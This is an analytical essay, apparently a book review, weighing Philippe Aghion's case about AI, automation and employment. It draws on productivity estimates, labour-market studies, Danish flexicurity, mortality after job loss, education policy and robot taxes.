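Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity much less than Aghion does. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average saving on each. About 20% of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI, and he expected firms to find it worthwhile to use AI in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early trials suggested that AI would save 27% of labour costs on these tasks, or about 14% of their total costs. This gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

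This argument is strong because an optimist has to answer it by naming the tasks and the savings. Even if AI performs impressively in a demonstration, it adds little to national productivity if the task is a small part of what people do. Acemoglu also argued that the early trials had tested AI on easy tasks with clear measures of success, so harder tasks would probably bring smaller savings.

Automation that raises productivity a little could be worse for workers than automation that raises it a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that, in Aghion and colleagues' summary, are just good enough to replace people but not good enough to lower costs by much. A customer-service program that saves a company 5% may eliminate jobs without lowering prices enough to attract many new buyers. The productivity effect described in the book is then too weak to make up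 for the displacement.

Aghion and Bunel applied Acemoglu's framework with their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the numbers that go into the formula. Those numbers came from research on AI models from 2023 or earlier, and the models have improved greatly since. Better models raise both the number of tasks that AI can do and the saving on each, which makes Acemoglu's low growth forecast less convincing. They also displace more workers, so Aghion could be wrong about jobs even if he is right about growth.

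### From software to whole projects

The French study does not cover generative AI, the kind that writes text and code on request. The firms in the sample mostly bought ready-made software for tasks such as analysing data or recognising speech, and the employment data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

Later evidence is mixed. *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* covers more than 75 million online job advertisements in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg from 2018 to 2023. Advertisements in occupations exposed to AI increased, and those listing AI skills rose by 29%. But advertisements don't measure employment, and the data end too early to show much of generative AI's effect. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no significant effect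 of chatbots on pay or hours through 2024.

The most worrying results concern young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The difference remained after the economists controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so a general hiring freeze at technology companies cannot easily explain it. It appeared mainly in occupations where AI tends to do the work rather than assist with it. The French study sorted workers by occupation, not age, so it could have missed such a pattern even with later data.

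AI agents, which carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, differ more from the software in the French study. When a program sorts invoices, accountants still do the rest of their job, and a growing firm needs more of them. But if an agent completes whole projects, much less work is left for people, however many projects the firm sells.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and co-authors introduced in October 2025, gives an idea of how quickly this has changed. It tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

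A rough calculation assumes that clients give AI every project it can do well and people do the rest. To keep the same number of freelancers busy, the number of projects would then have to grow by less than 3% if AI can do 2.5% of them well, and by 70% if it can do 41.3%. Lower prices would bring in some of that extra work, and clients would still need people to check the results, since they cannot know in advance which projects an agent will get right. The index covers only work that freelancers can deliver online, which leaves out most jobs in a factory, hospital or shop.

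## Flexicurity, education and robot taxes

When a machine or a competitor makes a job obsolete, Aghion, Antonin and Bunel want the government to protect the worker rather than the job. A rule that keeps an outdated plant open also holds back new firms that might have hired its workers. Guellec quotes their description of capitalism as "a spirited horse", which the state should guide rather than stop.

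### How flexicurity works

Their model is Denmark, where the state combines easy dismissal and generous benefits with compulsory training and job-search programmes for unemployed people. Kreiner and Svarer (2022), in *Danish Flexicurity*, conclude that easy dismissal and generous benefits are not enough without these programmes. Benefits that replace most of a wage give people less reason to look for work, and appeal most to those least keen to find it. The courses and meetings make claiming benefits without searching less attractive, and can teach something useful to participants who are looking for work. According to Kreiner and Svarer, Denmark spends more on such programmes than any other OECD country and evaluates them partly through randomized experiments.

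In a June 2026 interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, Aghion said that Danes who lose their jobs receive 90% of their salary for two years. But the benefit is capped, at about $628 a week in 2015 according to the economist Alexandra Roulet in INSEAD Knowledge's *Unemployment Doesn't Have to Be So Damaging*. At that level, only people who had earned less than about $700 a week received the full 90%, and someone who had earned $1,400 received 45%. Roulet studied the years 2001 to 2006, when people could claim for up to four years, so her evidence comes from a more generous system than the one Aghion now recommends.

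### Job turnover and life satisfaction

Chapter 11 of the book draws on research about how job creation and destruction affect people. *Creative Destruction and Subjective Well-Being* (Aghion, Akcigit, Deaton and Roulet, 2016) compared 363 American metropolitan areas between 2008 and 2011.

They began with a model in which every innovation makes one firm obsolete and puts its worker out of a job. The value of having a job, E, satisfies

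ρE = w + x(U − E) + Ė

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, w is the wage, x is the rate at which new firms displace old ones, U is the value of being unemployed and Ė is the growth of E over time. A higher x makes it more likely that a worker falls from E to U, but it also speeds up growth and so raises Ė. Unemployment benefits raise U, which makes the fall smaller.

To test the model, the economists used a Gallup survey in which more than 550,000 Americans aged 18 to 60 placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. They measured creative destruction by job turnover, which is the percentage of jobs created in a year plus the percentage destroyed. Turnover averaged 26%.

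Comparing areas with the same unemployment rate, they found that people were more satisfied where turnover was higher. Satisfaction was 0.06 points higher on the ladder in an area with 28.3% turnover than in one with 23.5%, about the same gain as that associated with a fall in unemployment from 9.4% to 6.7%. Without the control for unemployment, the difference was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. In the data on individuals, it almost disappeared.

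Whether to control for unemployment depends on the question. The years 2008 to 2011 include a severe recession, which raised unemployment for reasons unrelated to innovation, and the control removes some of that distortion. But in the basic model, turnover also causes unemployment, so holding unemployment constant leaves out part of the harm. The weaker result, without the control, deserves more weight as a measure of the total effect of creative destruction.

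Happier places may also attract new firms. When Aghion and colleagues followed the same areas over time, the estimated effect of turnover fell by about two thirds and was significant only at the 10% level. They prefer to compare different areas because turnover changes slowly and four years is a short period. That is reasonable, but it leaves more room for other differences between places to affect the estimate.

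The result on benefits supports the book's policy more directly. Job destruction lowered life satisfaction, but less so in states with higher maximum unemployment benefits. A one-standard-deviation increase in generosity reduced this effect by 33% in the area data and by 40% in the individual data, although the second estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. States with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, so the benefits may not explain all of the difference.

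None of these results isolates automation. Job turnover includes restaurants that open, shops that go bankrupt and factories that move abroad, but it doesn't include changes in someone's work when a machine leaves the number of jobs the same. The separate results for job creation and destruction are still relevant. Each extra percentage point of job creation was associated with a gain of 0.056 points on the ladder, and each extra percentage point of destruction with a loss of 0.034. If automation destroys jobs in one city and creates them in another, people in the first city will probably be less satisfied even if national employment doesn't fall.

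### Health after job loss in Denmark and the United States

Aghion's case for the Danish system also rests on health. In *Job maker or job taker?* (2025), he contrasts Denmark with the "deaths of despair" in the United States and argues that policy largely explains the difference. Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the term, found that death rates among middle-aged white Americans without a university degree had risen since the late 1990s, as more of them died from drug overdoses, suicide and alcohol. But they studied whole groups of the population, so their figures do not show how many of the dead had lost a job, or how many had lost it to a machine.

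Studies of individual workers show the effect of losing a job more clearly. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, found that men in Pennsylvania who were laid off from long-held jobs still had annual death rates 10 to 15% above normal twenty years later. If that increase lasted for life, a worker laid off at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Roulet reports that the men's death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the first year.

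Roulet looked for the same pattern in Denmark. She followed about 25,000 people whose workplaces closed between 2001 and 2006 and compared them with people whose workplaces stayed open, matching the two groups by age, sex, pay, occupation, employment history and other characteristics. Household income after taxes and benefits fell by only 6% in the year after the closure. She found no significant increase in deaths, hospital stays, doctor visits or purchases of antidepressants and opioid painkillers.

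Their careers did not recover as well. Five years later, they were twice as likely as the comparison group to have left the labour force, and they earned 12% less before tax. Denmark protected their incomes and perhaps their health, but its retraining and job-search programmes did not help many of them return to the careers they would otherwise have had.

Another Danish study contradicts the finding on health. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, compared 33,070 men whose plants closed between 1986 and 2002 with a much larger control group. The men had worked full-time and had rarely been unemployed. Their risk of death was 84% higher in the year they lost their jobs and 10% higher over the following twenty years. They were also more likely to attempt suicide and to need hospital treatment for mental illness or alcohol-related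 disease. These figures are close to the American ones. In Sweden, which also has generous benefits, the risk of death was 44% higher in the first four years after a closure, according to research cited in *Mortality Morbidity and Occupational Decline*.

The different periods may explain part of the disagreement. More than a third of the men in Browning and Heinesen's study lost their jobs between 1986 and 1990, before a 1994 reform made training and job search a central part of the Danish system. Chance may also explain part of it, because deaths at working age are rare. If 3 in 1,000 people normally die in a year, a group of 25,000 would have about 75 deaths, and that number could easily vary by 15 or more. Roulet might therefore have missed an increase of 10 or 15%, though hardly one of 84%.

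More recent evidence also casts doubt on her result for painkillers. Morthorst, Price and Thingholm (2025), in *The Effects of Layoffs on Opioid Use and Abuse*, studied mass layoffs in Denmark between 2000 and 2011. Laid-off workers took 65% more prescription opioids over the next five years, and their spouses took 40% more. The effect was about twice as large in the later years, which Roulet's study does not cover. The absolute increase was small, averaging about half a daily dose per worker per year, but that average includes a smaller group of people who began to use opioids regularly.

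Layoffs had almost no effect on opioid use where doctors prescribed few opioids. Danish doctors as a whole prescribe a lot of opioids, yet Denmark's drug-related death rate has barely changed in decades. Morthorst and colleagues attribute this mainly to easy access to treatment and to supervised rooms for drug users. So drug policy and health care probably explain part of the contrast that Aghion draws between Denmark and the United States, and a country would not get these by copying flexicurity.

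All of these studies cover closures or mass layoffs, whatever the cause. Workers replaced by machines could do worse. A welder whose plant goes bankrupt can look for another welding job, but may have to start again in a different trade if welding has been automated. Sullivan and von Wachter found larger increases in mortality among workers who lost more of their earnings, which suggests that losing a trade would be especially harmful. But unlike a closing plant, a growing firm that buys machines may be able to move its workers to other tasks.

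### Regions, trust and public money

Guellec accepts that flexicurity works for short spells between jobs, but doubts that it can help when a whole region loses its economic base. Advice and retraining help little if there are no employers nearby. Browning and Heinesen provide some support for this, finding that job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, innovation likewise did more damage to well-being when it was harder for unemployed people and employers to find each other.

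Workers can move to another region, but as Gordon pointed out, falling house prices can trap the families who most need to leave. Flexicurity could still be better than the alternatives in such places, because it at least keeps people out of poverty while they look for work. But it doesn't create jobs, so a country that expects job losses from automation to be concentrated in a few industrial towns would also need a regional policy.

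Other economists doubt that the system can work outside Scandinavia. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc argued in 2009 that generous unemployment insurance depends on civic attitudes. In surveys, Danes are much less likely than the French to say it is acceptable to claim benefits they aren't entitled to, and the same insurance costs more where this attitude is more common. Checks and compulsory programmes can partly replace trust, but they are expensive. A government with large debts might therefore adopt the cheap part, easy dismissal, and postpone the rest. Workers would then carry more risk, so the order of the reforms matters as much as their final design.

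### Education

In the book's programme, education is meant to help workers move into new jobs and to allow more people to become inventors. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel can support the first aim with their own finding that the least educated workers lost most from robots in France. But those robots did manual work, while AI can also do office work. Aghion says AI may not create jobs for some office workers, including legal secretaries and administrative assistants.

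He is somewhat reassured by a study of 5,179 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors. Agents with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems per hour, and the least experienced and least skilled resolved 35% more. The tool seems to have passed on the habits of the best agents, which could reduce inequality between workers. It could also reduce the value of experience and the number of agents a company needs, and the study of one firm does not show which effect is larger. Brynjolfsson later found that young Americans lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, which is a reason for caution.

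Aghion's advice on schools is traditional, in that he wants children to read books, write well and learn to prove things in mathematics before they use AI. In Mines Paris' *AI, a "runaway horse" to be tamed to transform the economy*, he also calls for schools that teach people how to learn and for training throughout their careers. Teaching general skills makes sense when nobody knows which occupations will grow, but it helps children more than it helps a 50-year-old who has just lost a job.

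In a 2019 study, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty, Xavier Jaravel and co-authors linked American patent records to tax and school data. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Differences in ability explained only part of this gap, because it remained among children with equal maths scores at primary school. Children who grew up near inventors were also more likely to become inventors, often in the same field.

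This is strong evidence that the United States wastes talent. More schooling might not fix the problem, since the study suggests that the people children meet matter as well as what they learn in class. Mentoring or internships might do more than extra lessons. More inventors would raise growth but might not help the workers their inventions displace, so this part of the programme complements flexicurity but cannot replace it.

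### Should governments tax robots?

Aghion opposes a robot tax because he thinks firms that automate grow and hire, so taxing automation would reduce employment. But these firms also take business from domestic competitors, which weakens this argument.

A better argument against a robot tax comes from the French factory study, which found that industries gained jobs from machinery mainly where they faced foreign competition. If France alone taxed machines, its exporters would become more expensive than German or Italian ones, and some of their jobs would move abroad. This argument does not apply to industries that sell only at home. It would also be much weaker if France's main competitors agreed to tax machines too, although such an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce.

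Supporters of a tax can also reply that governments already favour machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of roughly 25 to 34%, and equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. Suppose a task costs 100 before tax if a person does it and 110 if a machine does. With a 30% tax on labour and a 5% tax on machines, the firm pays 130 for the person and about 116 for the machine. It automates even though the machine uses more resources, and the worker loses a job without any gain in productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about such "so-so technologies".

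A government could correct this by cutting taxes on labour instead of taxing robots. That would largely answer the objection about foreign competition, since hiring would become cheaper and machines would cost no more than before. But the government would have to raise the money elsewhere, and flexicurity is already expensive. If AI reduces the labour share, taxes on wages will also bring in less just as more people need benefits, which makes some taxation of capital harder to avoid.

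However, the American tax break for equipment that Mark Curtis and co-authors studied increased factory employment, so ending such advantages could eliminate manufacturing jobs. A tax aimed only at machines that replace people would avoid some of those losses, but officials would have to identify those machines. Even with detailed factory records, Aghion and his co-authors could not fully separate automation from ordinary investment. Software would be even harder to classify, because the same program can assist one worker and replace another.

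A temporary tax may be easier to defend. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded from a theoretical model that governments should tax robots until workers who are too old to change occupation have retired. Their reasoning addresses a gap in the book's programme, since Roulet's results show that many people do not return to work even with Danish support. Direct payments to these workers would help them without slowing automation, but only if the government can identify them.

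### The same policies for AI

Aghion gave similar advice about AI in Barcelona in June 2026. "To harness the job creation potential we need education and flexicurity," he said, according to The New Barcelona Post's *The visit of Philippe Aghion (Nobel Prize in Economics 2025) to Barcelona*. Cercle d'Economia's *Nobel Laureate Philippe Aghion launches a new IPI and BSC series* reports that he also argued the state's role in training and protecting workers is now "more important than ever".

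Vazquez (2026) reports in *¿La IA te dejará sin empleo?* that Aghion wants governments to encourage billionaires to set up foundations that help fund education and unemployment support, and to tax those who refuse as heavily as possible. He would therefore tax the fortunes that innovation creates rather than the machines. Very high taxes on successful innovators are in some tension with the book's principle that inventors need a reward, although a tax only on billionaires would leave most of that reward in place.

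In Brussels in November, Aghion urged the EU to encourage new AI companies, relax its limits on state aid and strengthen protection for workers, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026). The speed of AI makes protecting workers more difficult. Aghion acknowledged in Barcelona that AI may destroy jobs before it creates new ones, and two years of benefits can cover only a short delay. Retraining also depends on knowing which jobs will still exist when the course ends. An accountant who retrains for another office job may use up part of the two years and then find that AI has taken over much of that work too.
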